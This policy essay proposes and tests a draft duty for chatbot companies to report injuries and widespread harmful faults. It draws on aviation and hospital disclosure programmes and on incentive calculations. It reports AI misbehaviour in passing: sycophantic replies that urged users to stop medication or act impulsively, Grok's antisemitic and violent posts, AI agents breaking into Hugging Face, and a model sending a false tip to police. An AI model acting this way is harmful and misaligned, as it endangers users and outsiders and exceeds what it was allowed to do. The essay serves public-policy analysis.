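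For injuries, the reporting deadline should start when the company receives a credible complaint, since one such message is enough to show that something may have gone wrong. The company may not learn of the harm itself for months, and starting the deadline only once engineers confirm the fault would reward a slow investigation. For widespread faults, the deadline should start when the company has some evidence of a pattern, because a single odd reply proves little.

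### Who receives the reports

A regulator is the natural recipient of incident reports if the purpose is accountability, but a body with no power to punish may receive more of them. According to Wei and Heim, regulators sometimes have a reason to avoid collecting reports that make them look bad.

Most of the proposals would send reports to a government body, but they differ on which one. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience would have the UK's technology department start with the most urgent gap and eventually collect reports from all the country's regulators. The plan for a reporting hub at NIST, published by the Federation of American Scientists, would guarantee that only government agencies could see sensitive technical details. Dixon and Frase leave the choice open, as long as the recipient is independent of the company. They would also add a separate board to investigate the worst incidents,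 as the National Transportation Safety Board does for plane crashes. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) would also give key information to independent experts from universities and civil society, who would advise both developers and governments.

The experts would be useful for chatbot incidents, because a regulator is unlikely to employ enough psychiatrists to judge whether a reply worsened someone's delusion. But involving them means more people would read private conversations, so they should usually get copies without names.

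Companies can easily end up having to report to too many recipients. Wei and Heim found that 22 US federal agencies had at least 45 requirements for reporting cybersecurity incidents, some of them duplicates. The Coast Guard's National Response Center avoids such duplication by taking reports of oil spills, railway accidents and other emergencies in one place and passing each to the right agency. A chatbot company could likewise report to a single office, which could send medical cases to health officials and data leaks to the privacy authority.

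The recipient also needs people who can act. The Future Society (2026), a non-profit, listed "response capacity exists on paper only" among the findings in its report on the 2025 Athens Roundtable, a discussion of serious AI incidents. Gailmard and colleagues contrast the US AI Safety Institute's 2024 budget of $10 million with the $4 billion that Amazon alone had invested in Anthropic.

### What the reports contain

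CSET recommends that each mandatory report cover the type of incident, the harm and its severity, technical data, who was affected, and the circumstances. It also recommends an independent agency to investigate what could not be known at the time of reporting. Sidhu and colleagues propose reporting in stages. The first report identifies the system and describes how people were using it, the type and approximate amount of harm, and the suspected causes. Detailed technical and causal analysis can follow later. The reporter marks how certain each fact is and describes what the system did without trying to explain it.

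The form should also record whether the faulty version is still running and who first noticed the problem. The final report should add the number of people exposed, the rate of bad replies before and after any change, what the company has established about the cause, and the evidence that the fix worked.

Companies filing compulsory reports normally have to identify themselves, but the people in those reports need protection. Removing their names may not be enough. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) warns that a rare combination of detailed categories can identify someone. For example, a psychiatric ward may have had only one patient in a given week who stopped lithium after talking to a chatbot. The paper suggests releasing different amounts of detail to the public, to researchers who need to reproduce the failure and to courts. The public version of the lithium report could give the month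 and the type of medicine, while the regulator kept the exact date and the drug's name.

### Telling users and correcting the fault

A law can rely on users reading a public statement, or require the company to contact everyone exposed to the faulty reply. Individual notice is better when the company can identify the conversations, since most users will never read a company's blog. A public statement is quick, however, and a badly targeted message could frighten people whose doctors had told them to change their treatment. The individual notice should state what was wrong with the reply and what to do now.

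Some of the people affected are not users. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which disclosed the breach five days before OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible. The subject of a sexualised image made by a chatbot may have no account with the company. A duty to notify "users" would leave both out, so "affected people the company can identify" is a better phrase.

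The company could correct the fault on its own or wait for an official. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025), which concerns national security, would have a government agency help amend the company's safety procedures after an incident. That makes sense for a stolen model or a weapons risk, but a chatbot company should be able to restore an earlier version within an hour without asking anyone, provided it keeps the faulty version for later tests.

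### Objections to compulsory reporting

Cost is the simplest objection. Filling in a form is fairly cheap, but measuring how often a chatbot gives harmful replies costs far more. Suppose one health conversation in 10,000 contains a harmful reply, and the company wants to estimate that rate to within about 20%. For a rate *p*, the number of conversations it has to examine is roughly:

*n* = (1.96 / 0.2)² / *p* = 96 / 0.0001 = 960,000

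A company can't have doctors read 960,000 conversations every quarter. It would need software to find the likely cases, doctors to check a sample of them, and another sample to estimate how many cases the software missed.

These costs give large firms an advantage. If the work costs $1 million a year, a company with a billion users pays a tenth of a cent per user, while a start-up with 10,000 users pays $100. Gailmard and colleagues note that companies sometimes lobby for regulation because it protects them from competitors. Drafters can largely avoid this problem by exempting small operators from measurement while still requiring them to report injuries.

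The Frontier Model Forum also warns that broad definitions would bring in so many reports that officials would overlook the serious ones, and that vague definitions would lead companies to report different things, so nobody could compare the reports. The risk of too many reports is real, although the Forum's members have an obvious interest in a narrow duty. One chatbot can have more than a million conversations a week that show signs of suicidal planning. The answer is to define the events well and count the common ones, which would still leave companies with a good deal to report.

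The forum also fears that a reporting duty could reduce voluntary cooperation. Its members agreed in March 2025 to share certain information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. If companies had to report to the government every finding they passed to a competitor, they might share less. A law could state that sharing information does not by itself create a reporting duty, and that discussing an injury with competitors does not exempt a company from reporting it.

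### An illustrative duty

The duty below combines these choices so that they can be tested on real cases. It is not a recommendation, and the figures of 10,000 and one million users are arbitrary.

| | Part one: deaths and serious injuries | Part two: faults affecting many users | Part three: quarterly rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| What companies report | a death, or an injury that needs hospital treatment (including psychiatric admission), with a plausible link to the chatbot | a tendency to give replies that could foreseeably cause serious harm, including psychological harm, if at least 10,000 people have received such replies | how often the chatbot gives defined kinds of harmful reply, and the number of known near misses |
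| Who reports | operators and developers of any size | operators and developers of any size | operators with more than one million monthly users |
| The deadline starts when | an employee, or a routine search of messages, finds information that suggests the link | tests, monitoring or a pattern of complaints reasonably suggest the fault | the quarter ends |
| First deadline | 72 hours, to the regulator | five working days, to the regulator | 30 days, to the regulator |
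| Later deadline | full report within 15 days | notice to affected people and a public postmortem within 30 days | none |
| What the public sees | anonymised summaries | the postmortem | the rates and the method |

All the deadlines in a column have the same starting point. An operator and a developer can file jointly, and either can deny responsibility in the report. The kinds of reply defined in part three would include those that encourage suicide, self-harm or violence, reinforce a delusion, or encourage someone to stop prescribed treatment without medical advice.

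**Part one** would produce many reports of deaths that the chatbot had nothing to do with. Suppose ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users died by suicide at the average world rate of roughly 9 in 100,000 a year. That would be about 108,000 deaths a year even if ChatGPT never influenced anyone. Some of those people would have told it how they felt and received an imperfect reply. OpenAI would learn of only a small fraction, mainly through relatives, lawyers and journalists, so the number of reports would partly reflect publicity. Newspapers could still present that number as a death toll. The full reports would help separate the stronger cases from the weaker ones, but could rarely prove that a reply had caused a death.

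The second column has the opposite weakness, because it may be too slow to protect anyone. In the lithium case, engineers reproduced the fault on 8 April, so the company would have until about 15 April to tell the regulator and until 8 May, 68 days after the update, to tell users. A shorter deadline for urgent medical risks would help, but it would also lead to more mistaken warnings. Part two does at least require a report even when the company knows of no victim. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, argue that definitions need to include patterns of incidents as well as single events. Single reports miss faults such as one that slightly misleads thousands of people.

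Under **part three**, a company that looks harder for harmful replies would appear more dangerous. Imagine two chatbots that each give 1,000 harmful replies per million health conversations. One company's software finds 90% of them and the other's finds 30%, so they report rates of 900 and 300, and the careless company looks three times safer. A regulator could run the same test on both chatbots, but developers might then train their models to do well on that test. The regulator could also check a random sample of each company's conversations, which would be more reliable but more intrusive. Without one of these checks, the quarterly figures would be useful mainly for tracking a single company over time, and only while its detection method stayed the same.

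### A sample first report

This is how an invented company, Alderby, might complete the first report in the lithium case. Alderby both develops the model and operates the chatbot. The sister complained on 25 March, so the report was due on 28 March.

| Question | Answer | How certain |
|---|---|---|
| Type of report | first report under part one | known |
| Filed | 27 March, 16:40 | known |
| Company and role | Alderby, developer and operator | known |
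| Person responsible | head of user safety, who signed this report | known |
| How did you learn of the incident? | the user's sister wrote to the help desk on 25 March at 10:15 | known |
| What did the chatbot do? | The user wrote that he felt well and had decided to stop taking lithium. The chatbot congratulated him and did not suggest talking to a doctor. | known, from the log |
| When? | 1 March | known |
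| Which version? | Alderby Chat 4.2, released on 1 March | known |
| Is that version still in use? | yes | known |
| What harm followed? | admission to a psychiatric ward on 22 March | reported by the sister, not confirmed |
| Why is a link plausible? | the chatbot endorsed stopping the drug, and relapse is a recognised risk of stopping it | suspected |
| What else may have contributed? | he had already decided to stop before he wrote; other circumstances | unknown |
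| How many other people received similar replies? | search of the logs began on 26 March | unknown |
| Do other companies use this version? | yes, 14, including a pharmacy chain; Alderby alerted them on 27 March | known |
| What have you done so far? | saved the conversation and a copy of the model; began tests on 26 March; made no change to the chatbot | known |
| Whom have you told? | the sister, who has a copy of the conversation; no other users | known |
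| Full report due | 9 April | known |

The company could complete this in an afternoon, since most of the answers come from the complaint, the log and its release records. It does not have to establish why the chatbot behaved as it did. The most useful answer is probably that the updated version was still in use. An official who read that on 27 March could have asked Alderby to restore the old version while the tests continued. In the original story, the update stayed in place until 9 April.

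The full report would be due the same day, one day after the engineers reproduced the fault. Alderby could include the test results and the decision to withdraw the update, but it might not yet know which part of the training had caused the problem or how many people had stopped their medication. It would have to mark those answers as unknown and send them later, perhaps with the postmortem due on 8 May.

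## Getting companies to report promptly and fully

Alderby could complete its first report in an afternoon, but the regulator would probably not notice if it never sent one. Whether a disclosure duty works therefore depends largely on what a company expects to happen if it doesn't report.

### When silence is cheaper

Suppose that reporting a fault costs a company *C*, which includes staff time, lost customers and any lawsuits that follow. If the company stays silent, there is a probability *p* that somebody finds out. Discovery would cost it *L* in lawsuits and lost customers, plus a fine *F*. A company that wants to minimise its expected cost reports when:

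*C* < *p*(*L* + *F*)

Suppose Alderby has a yearly revenue of $10 billion, reporting the lithium fault would cost it $20 million, and discovery would cost it $50 million before any fine. California's maximum fine of $1 million would raise the cost of discovery to $51 million, so Alderby would gain by reporting only if the chance of discovery were above 39%. With no fine, the threshold would be 40%. A fine of 3% of revenue, or $300 million, would lower it to about 6%.

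A fault that produces harmful advice in private chats may have less than a 6% chance of being discovered, so the law also has to make discovery more likely. Suppose journalists and injured users' lawyers together have a 5% chance of exposing the fault, and an employee with a safe way to report it has a 10% chance of doing so. An auditor has a 10% chance of finding it if the company's logs are patchy and 20% if they are complete. If these chances are independent, the probability that journalists, lawyers or the employee reveal the fault is one minus the probability that none of them does, or 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 = 14.5%.

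| Who might expose the fault | Chance of discovery | Expected cost of silence, $1 million fine | Expected cost of silence, $300 million fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists and lawyers | 5% | $2.6 million | $17.5 million |
| Employees as well | 14.5% | $7.4 million | $50.8 million |
| Employees and an auditor with patchy logs | 23.1% | $11.8 million | $80.7 million |
| Employees and an auditor with complete logs | 31.6% | $16.1 million | $110.6 million |

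Reporting would cost Alderby $20 million, so if the fine were $1 million, it would stay silent in every row of the table. With the larger fine, it would report once employees had a safe way to come forward. A maximum fine based only on a percentage of revenue would be too lenient on a start-up with little revenue, so the maximum should be a fixed sum or a share of revenue, whichever is higher.

This calculation counts the man's relapse only if he sues. The model also treats the company as a single person. The manager who approved the update may prefer silence even when the company would gain by reporting, and an engineer who wants to report may fear for her job. Finally, the model assumes the company already knows about the fault. A heavy fine for hiding known faults gives a company a reason not to look for them, so the law should separately require it to test the chatbot and search complaints.

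Maximum fines can also overstate the expected cost of silence. If regulators usually imposed a tenth of the maximum, that cost would be $18.4 million in the third row, and Alderby would keep quiet again. But many companies report because the law requires it, without calculating what silence would cost.

### Confidential reporting in aviation

Confidentiality makes reporting less risky, and NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System relies on it. The FAA, which regulates US aviation, pays for the system but has promised not to ask NASA for the reports that pilots and others send in.

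The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains how NASA keeps reporters' identities confidential. The reporter's name is on a strip attached to the form. NASA stamps the strip, returns it as a receipt and normally keeps no copy. It then deletes anything that could identify the people involved. According to the FAA, NASA has never breached this confidentiality.

The receipt matters if the FAA learns of the mistake some other way, for example from radar. The agency can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if:

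- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years
- the pilot sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

NASA asks people not to submit reports of accidents or crimes, and forwards any it receives to the authorities with the names included.

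The system suits pilots better than companies. There are so many pilots that deleting a name and a flight number usually hides who made the mistake. A report about an update that made a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users more flattering would identify the company without naming it. Pilots can also learn from a near collision without knowing who was flying, but users need to know which chatbot gave the bad advice. Under the same rules, Alderby would get no protection for the man's hospital admission, because it is closer to an accident, but might get some for the case of the woman who ignored the advice about her blood-pressure tablets.

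Confidential reporting to a neutral body could work well for individual engineers. Someone at Alderby who saw worrying test results in March could have reported them without becoming known as the source. Finding a neutral body is harder. The Commerce Department's AI safety centre is an obvious candidate, but its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). An engineer might reasonably hesitate to confide in an agency if she did not know who else would read her report.

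#### The FAA's programme for companies

FAA's *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2024) describes a separate arrangement for airlines and repair stations. To qualify, a company must tell the FAA about an apparent violation within 24 hours of detecting it, and normally before the agency hears of it elsewhere. The violation must not be reckless or intentional, or cast doubt on whether the company is fit to operate. The company must also stop the violation immediately, agree on a lasting fix, and later audit that fix itself. In return, the FAA takes no action and withholds the records from the public.

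If the FAA rejects a company's voluntary disclosure, it can use everything in the disclosure as evidence. This deters companies from disclosing just to escape punishment, but it may also deter an honest company that isn't sure it qualifies. The voluntary programme does not cover defects that a manufacturer already has to report, so it supplements compulsory reporting.

Southwest Airlines showed how such a programme can fail. In March 2007 the airline realised it had missed compulsory inspections for fuselage cracks on 46 Boeing 737s, and told its FAA inspector the next day. According to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008), the inspector encouraged Southwest to make a formal disclosure, which would spare it a penalty, and did not ground the planes. The planes made 1,451 flights over the next eight days, carrying about 145,000 passengers.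 When Southwest finally inspected them, it found cracks in five.

The same inspector could accept and close the disclosure without a manager's review. Southwest's liaison with the FAA had previously worked under that inspector at the agency and had moved between the two jobs in two weeks. The FAA also kept accepting disclosures without checking that Southwest had fixed the underlying problem, and the airline broke four safety directives eight times between December 2006 and mid-2008. The inspector general recommended a second review of every disclosure and a two-year wait before former inspectors could act as an airline's liaison. A later FAA investigation found that the office overseeing Southwest had accepted disclosures of other events that did not qualify, including two accidents in 2019.

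A chatbot regulator could offer a similar bargain, but it should waive a fine only after the company has withdrawn the faulty version and notified the people exposed to it. Otherwise, Alderby could report the fault on 27 March, leave the update running and still avoid a fine.

### Limiting liability for companies that report

On 12 November 2026, officials from the White House's Super Intelligence Force advised federal agencies to limit AI companies' regulatory liability for cyber incidents, to encourage the companies to report them, according to the Bloomberg story *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026). The limits would apply for the next 12 months and possibly longer. The officials argued that older standards for taking action might be outdated and might discourage companies from sharing information. The account comes from one official, who was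 unnamed because the meeting was private.

A month earlier, the same task force had taken a much harder line. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes its warning to developers: "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated." The administration was then embracing legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) expected this to cause disputes over who should pay. A company deciding in November whether to report would have had good reason to wonder what the policy would be by spring.

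Under the incentive model, the effect of the advice depends on who gets the reduced penalties. If agencies reduce penalties only for companies that report, *C* falls and more companies come forward. If they reduce penalties for everyone, *F* falls too, and companies lose less by staying silent. Twelve months is also short, since an investigation can easily last longer. The advice concerns cyber incidents, so it would probably not cover a chatbot that encouraged someone to stop taking lithium.

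Advice to federal agencies also cannot stop state attorneys general or injured users from suing. For Alderby, lawsuits would probably be most of the cost of reporting. Lawmakers could grant companies that report immunity from these lawsuits, but the man would then lose his chance of compensation. A narrower protection would stop his lawyers from using the report itself to prove fault but let them use the evidence behind it. US healthcare has a precedent in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, which keeps certain voluntary safety reports out of most lawsuits but does not shield the patient's original medical records.

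A chatbot law could make the opinions in a company's incident report inadmissible in court but allow the facts as evidence. For example, Alderby's early suspicion that its update contributed to the relapse would be inadmissible, but the chat log, the test results and the date of the sister's complaint would still be admissible. A company should lose this protection if it reports late or lies. Without these limits, a company could keep its most damaging documents out of court by putting them in a report.

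### What happened when hospitals admitted mistakes

Companies often assume that admitting a fault invites lawsuits. Hospitals assumed the same, and some have tested the assumption. In July 2001 the University of Michigan Health System began investigating every malpractice claim, admitting any error it found and offering compensation. If it found no error, it explained why and defended the claim. By February 2003 it was also using reports from staff and families to find injuries that had not led to a claim.

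*Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) compared 1,131 claims from before and after the change, covering July 1995 to September 2007.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per month, per 100,000 patient encounters | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Those that became lawsuits | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Those that did not | 4.90 | 3.77 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |
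| Average cost of a lawsuit | $405,921 | $228,308 |
| Share of closed claims that led to payment | 50.5% | 42.8% |

Liability costs fell by 59% relative to the hospitals' revenue. Claims that never became lawsuits also fell, but that drop could be due to chance. Internal incident reports from staff rose from 2,660 in 2001 to 15,650 in the 2008 financial year, so linking the reporting system to open disclosure did not deter staff from reporting.

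The study cannot show that candour caused the improvement. It had no comparison group, Michigan had restricted malpractice suits in 1994, and claims were falling across the state. But the health system spent about 39% less than it had forecast, which is some evidence of a real effect. It also employed nearly all its doctors and owned its insurer, so it could settle a case without asking anyone else. Above all, it offered money along with the explanation, so the results may not apply to an organisation that only discloses.

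Later evidence from Massachusetts is better controlled but supports more cautious conclusions. *Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals' Malpractice Claims And Costs* (Kachalia, Sands and colleagues, 2018) compared four hospitals that adopted a similar programme with others that did not. New claims and legal defence costs improved at some of the four, and liability did not worsen at any. *Outcomes In Two Massachusetts Hospital Systems Give Reason For Optimism* (Mello, Kachalia and colleagues, 2017) found that only 5% of the events in such programmes led to claims or lawsuits. The median payment, where the hospital owed one, was $75,000.

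Many US states have tried a simpler law, which keeps a doctor's apology out of court. *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi, 2019) found that these laws made non-surgeons more likely to be sued and increased the average payment. One explanation is that patients learned from the apology about a mistake they would not otherwise have discovered. Ho and Liu, however, found that payments were 13% lower in states with apology laws, according to the review *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics*. But their data included only cases that ended in a payment, so the study could not show whether more patients had sued.

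The explanation about patients' knowledge suggests that disclosure would bring chatbot companies more lawsuits, because users know even less than patients do. Imagine that a faulty update has put 100 people in hospital. If the company stays silent, five of them suspect the chatbot and 60% of those five sue, so the company faces three lawsuits. If it discloses the fault, 80 of them learn about it. Even if disclosure also cut the share who sue from 60% to 21%, the same proportional drop as the fall in lawsuits in Michigan, the company would face about 17 lawsuits. Most of the extra lawsuits would come from people with a real grievance, so a lawmaker should not count them as a failure of disclosure. But the company will still want to avoid them, and the hospital studies give it little reason to expect that honesty will save it money.

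### Whistleblowers, logs and auditors

Employees are often the only people who know that a fault exists and that the company has not reported it. California's SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents, but the lithium update would not qualify as one. Even without a whistleblower section, a disclosure law would help protect employees in California, because the state's general employment law covers workers who tell an agency about a breach of any statute. Other states' laws vary, so a federal disclosure law should include its own protection for employees who report and override any contract that forbids them to do so.

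Protection from dismissal may not be enough for someone who could lose a career and valuable shares. Under a 2015 law, NHTSA can pay car industry whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects, if the penalties exceed $1 million. In 2021 it paid more than $24 million to a former Hyundai engineer. Whistleblowers would get nothing under the same formula if a chatbot law set a maximum fine of $1 million, which is another reason to set the maximum higher.

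Two FAA inspectors exposed the Southwest case by complaining about their own agency. After one of them raised concerns, the FAA took him off oversight for five months because of an anonymous complaint that nobody substantiated. It merely transferred the inspector who had let the planes fly. A chatbot law should therefore also protect the regulator's staff and let them take complaints outside their own office.

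A whistleblower's account is much stronger if the records still exist. Once a reporting deadline has started, the company should have to keep the conversation, the model version, the model's standing instructions, the test results and any decision not to report. Otherwise it could gain by deleting them. In the last row of the table, with a $1 million fine, silence costs Alderby an expected $16.1 million. If Alderby deleted its logs and the auditor then found nothing, that cost would fall to $7.4 million. Therefore, either the penalty for destroying records has to be larger than the penalty for hiding the fault, or courts could presume that the missing records were damaging. A duty to keep records would conflict with some users' wish to delete their chats, but a company could keep a locked copy of only the conversations relevant to the fault and delete it when the case closed.

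An auditor can check whether a company has dismissed complaints that it should have reported. If 1% of the dismissed complaints were reportable, and the auditor read *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one would be:

1 − 0.99^*n*

With 300 complaints, that is about 95%. This is a manageable amount of reading, but the figure holds only if the auditor recognises a reportable case and the company has handed over every complaint. The regulator should choose the auditor, or at least the sample, because a company that can hire and dismiss its auditor has some influence over what the auditor looks for.

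The yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028 need not cover ordinary chatbot harm. In a voluntary accord with the Trump administration, leading AI developers endorsed outside auditors. According to Eastland, Trump called the accord "morally binding", but in practice a company can ignore it. Inspections also can't deter companies if they don't take place. When Southwest made its disclosure, FAA inspectors had not completed 21 key inspections of the airline in at least five years.

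### Fines for reporting late

A company that has missed its deadline faces a different choice. If the fine for reporting late is the same as the fine for concealment, it will pay *F* whether it comes forward or gets caught, so it reports only when:

*C* + *F* < *p*(*L* + *F*)

With a $300 million fine, reporting late would cost Alderby $320 million and being discovered would cost it $350 million. It would be better off coming forward only if the chance of discovery was above 91%. Once Alderby had missed the deadline, a fine large enough to encourage prompt reporting would therefore discourage it from reporting at all.

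A daily fine avoids most of this problem. At $200,000 a day, a report 30 days late would cost Alderby $6 million in fines and $26 million in all. Alderby would gain by reporting if the chance of discovery was above about 7%. The full fine should apply only if somebody else exposes the fault first. The daily fine has to be high enough to deter delay, or a company could choose to pay it for another month to prepare its defence.

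A company should face no penalty for writing "unknown" in an incident report when it does not know the answer, but leaving out a fact that its staff already had should count as not reporting. Requiring a named executive to sign the report helps enforce this, because it gives the executive a reason to ask the engineers what is missing.

### What to publish, and when

Keeping reports secret makes companies willing to file them, but it can also hide a regulator's failure to act. One of the Southwest whistleblowers had urged the FAA since 2006 to review how airlines followed its safety directives, but the agency did not begin such a review until details of the 2007 disclosure became public. Until then, passengers had no way to know they might be on an uninspected plane.

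Users exposed to a fault need to be told immediately, but doctors and other developers can usually wait a few weeks for a description of it. Researchers looking for trends can wait for a yearly summary, though it is little use as a warning. If a state published one each January, the public would first read about Alderby's March update ten months later, and the summary probably wouldn't name the company.

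A reasonable compromise is to publish each report automatically after 90 days, with the product named and users' details removed. The regulator could delay publication if it would identify a patient or help attackers exploit a weakness the company had not yet fixed. Unlike under section 6(b), where the consumer safety agency has to work to release a company's name, the company would have to give a reason for keeping its name secret. Bad medical advice would rarely justify a delay, because attackers cannot use it to harm others.

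Publication would make reporting more expensive, though. If it raised Alderby's cost of reporting from $20 million to $30 million, the chance of discovery needed to make reporting worthwhile would rise from about 6% to 9% with the $300 million fine, and from 39% to 59% with the $1 million fine. A regulator with large fines and good auditors can publish a great deal and still receive reports, but one with neither may receive very few unless it keeps them confidential.

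## A draft duty tested on past failures

A company that wants to comply still has to work out whether the duty covers a particular failure. Part one of the illustrative duty requires companies to report deaths and serious injuries within 72 hours. Part two requires them to report, within five working days, dangerous faults that have reached at least 10,000 people. Part three requires large operators to publish rates of harmful replies every quarter.

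The table applies parts one and two to six real failures and a control. The control is ChatGPT's repeated claim that "strawberry" contains two r's, an error widely mocked in 2024 that a sensible duty should not cover. The last column applies California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act as if all three had been in force at the time and, for the AI Act, as if the events had happened in the EU.

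| Case | Does the draft apply? | First report due | Who would have received it | What they would have learned earlier | SB 53, RAISE or EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o sycophancy, 2025 | yes, part two | 2 May 2025 | regulator; exposed users by 27 May | at first nothing; later, how many people received dangerous replies | EU only, and only if OpenAI knew of a serious injury |
| Grok's posts, July 2025 | doubtful, part two | 15 July 2025, if it applies | regulator | nothing | EU doubtful, as an infringement of fundamental rights |
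| Gemini images, 2024 | no | none | nobody | nothing | probably none |
| ChatGPT data exposure, 2023 | no | none | nobody | nothing | EU doubtful, though data protection law applied |
| False police tip, 2026 | no | none | nobody | nothing | none |
| Tumbler Ridge, before the attack | no | none | nobody | nothing | none |
| Tumbler Ridge, after the attack | yes, part one, if ChatGPT replied unsafely | about 23 February 2026 | regulator | ChatGPT's replies, about nine months earlier | EU probably, if the replies contributed |
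| "Strawberry" | no | none | nobody | nothing | none |

SB 53 and the RAISE Act would not have required a report in any row. The draft does better, but the GPT-4o update is the only case it clearly covers, and it covers Tumbler Ridge too late to help the victims. The draft correctly requires no report for the control. Far more than 10,000 people probably saw the wrong spelling, but miscounting letters doesn't lead to hospitalization. If the same weakness made a chatbot miscount the tablets in a daily dose, part two would apply.

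### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI knew by Sunday 27 April 2025 that the update was misbehaving. The first report would have been due five working days later, on Friday 2 May. OpenAI published its full account that day, so a regulator would have learned nothing new from the report. The duty would have helped by requiring OpenAI to notify, by 27 May, the people who had received dangerous replies. OpenAI would also have had to state in its final report how many there were, a number it has not published.

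The threshold of 10,000 people would hardly have mattered. OpenAI had 500 million weekly users at the time, so dangerous replies to one in every 50,000 of them would have met it. The company might have disputed that the replies were dangerous, since its first post described only discomfort and distress. That would have been difficult after 2 May, when OpenAI wrote that the update had validated users' doubts and urged impulsive actions.

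A quarterly rate might have hidden the fault. The faulty version was in use for about five of the quarter's 91 days. Suppose it had the failure rates of the invented lithium update, which applauded stopping medication in 90 of 1,000 test conversations instead of 2. The average for the quarter would have been:

(86 × 2 + 5 × 90) / 91 = 6.8 per 1,000

A regulator would notice that. But if the update had only doubled the rate, from 2 to 4, the quarterly average would have risen to 2.1, which looks like ordinary variation. Under part three, the company should therefore report a separate rate for each version of the chatbot, including versions it withdrew after a few days.

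### Offence without injury

xAI saw Grok's bad replies on the morning of 8 July 2025, according to the company statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. A report under part two would have been due on 15 July. Çelebi (2025), in *xAI apologizes for Grok’s antisemitic and violent posts*, dates the apology to Saturday 12 July, so xAI beat the deadline by three days.

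It is unclear whether xAI would have had to report. It would be hard to show that reading praise for Hitler could foreseeably cause serious harm to a particular person. The case for reporting the violent posts is stronger. The draft also counts only people who "received" a reply. That works for a private chat, but when Grok answers one person on X, thousands of others read the reply too. It also doesn't work for the sexualised images that Grok made some months later, because the people harmed were those in the photographs, who may never have used the chatbot. Part two should count everyone a fault could seriously harm, whether or not they received the reply.

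The Gemini images are an easier case. They were inaccurate and sometimes insulting, but nobody has linked them to an injury, so Google would have had no duty to report them. A drafter who wants such cases reported could add offensive content to the list of reportable harms, but there are two good reasons not to.

One problem with a duty to report offensive replies is that governments would help decide what counts as offensive. Maginative notes that Turkey blocked some of Grok's content in July 2025 after the chatbot insulted President Erdogan. The duty would regularly give governments like Turkey's reports of insults to investigate. In the United States, it would probably face a First Amendment challenge.

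The other reason is that companies could never stop reporting such failures. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) wrote for Google that he could not promise Gemini would never again produce embarrassing or offensive results. People also expose this kind of failure well without a law. After a week of public ridicule, Google paused Gemini's generation of pictures of people on a Thursday and explained the failure the next day, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*. A reporting duty is more useful for failures in private conversations, which nobody else sees.

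### The data leak

The draft covers a chatbot's "replies", so it does not apply to the 2023 data exposure, which was caused by how OpenAI's servers handled stored information. Stretching "replies" to include such leaks would duplicate existing law. Under the EU's data protection rules, a 72-hour deadline starting on 20 March would have ended on 23 March. ForkLog's *ChatGPT outage exposed subscribers’ payment information* shows that OpenAI announced the payment leak on 24 March. The company could argue that the deadline for the payment details started later, since it found that part of the problem only on deeper investigation.

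The case does help answer an objection companies may raise to part two, that they cannot work out which users a fault has reached. OpenAI combined several sources of data to identify the affected subscribers and notify them. Finding everyone whom ChatGPT encouraged to stop a medication would be harder, because someone has to judge the replies, but the company would have the text of those replies and the account that received each one.

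### When the police need to know

The draft would not require a report of Anthropic's false tip. The tip came from an internal test, and the draft covers only chatbots used by the public. The tip also hurt nobody and went to one police department rather than 10,000 people, so a public chatbot that can fill in forms could do the same thing and the draft would still not require a report.

A regulator could have done little with such a report anyway. The police needed to know that the witness did not exist. The draft could add a rule that when a company learns its chatbot has sent false or unauthorised information to someone outside the conversation, it must tell the recipient within 24 hours. Under that rule, Anthropic would have had to contact the police by 29 September, eight days before it did.

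The draft fails more seriously in the Tumbler Ridge case. When OpenAI banned Jesse Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025, part one did not apply because nobody had been hurt, and part two did not apply because her account showed a dangerous user rather than a fault that had reached thousands of people. Even if the draft had required a report, a regulatory process that takes five working days is no substitute for contacting the police. Rewording parts one and two would not fix this, so the law needs a separate duty to tell the police about serious and credible threats.

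With one correction, part one would have been useful after the attack. As drafted, it applies only if the chatbot encouraged the user or failed to respond safely. At first only OpenAI could read the replies, so it could have decided that ChatGPT had answered well and reported nothing. If a user discusses violence with a chatbot and then kills someone, the company should have to send the conversations to the regulator, whatever it thinks of the replies.

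The date in the table assumes that the 72 hours started no later than 20 February, about when the ban became public. The full report would have been due on 7 March. Instead, after months of litigation, a federal judge ordered OpenAI to release most of the conversations on 8 December. A regulator could have read them in March without publishing them, and could also have asked who decided not to call the police. According to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), British Columbia bases its claim that leaders overruled the safety team on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. It is also asking the court to change how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence, but that order would bind only OpenAI.

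### What the company should have noticed

The draft's deadlines start when a company finds a problem or has good reason to suspect one. A stricter law could start them when the company should have detected the problem. The next table compares the two, applying part two's deadline of five working days to every case, including those the draft does not cover. The stricter dates assume that good testing would have found each fault on the day it first reached people outside the company.

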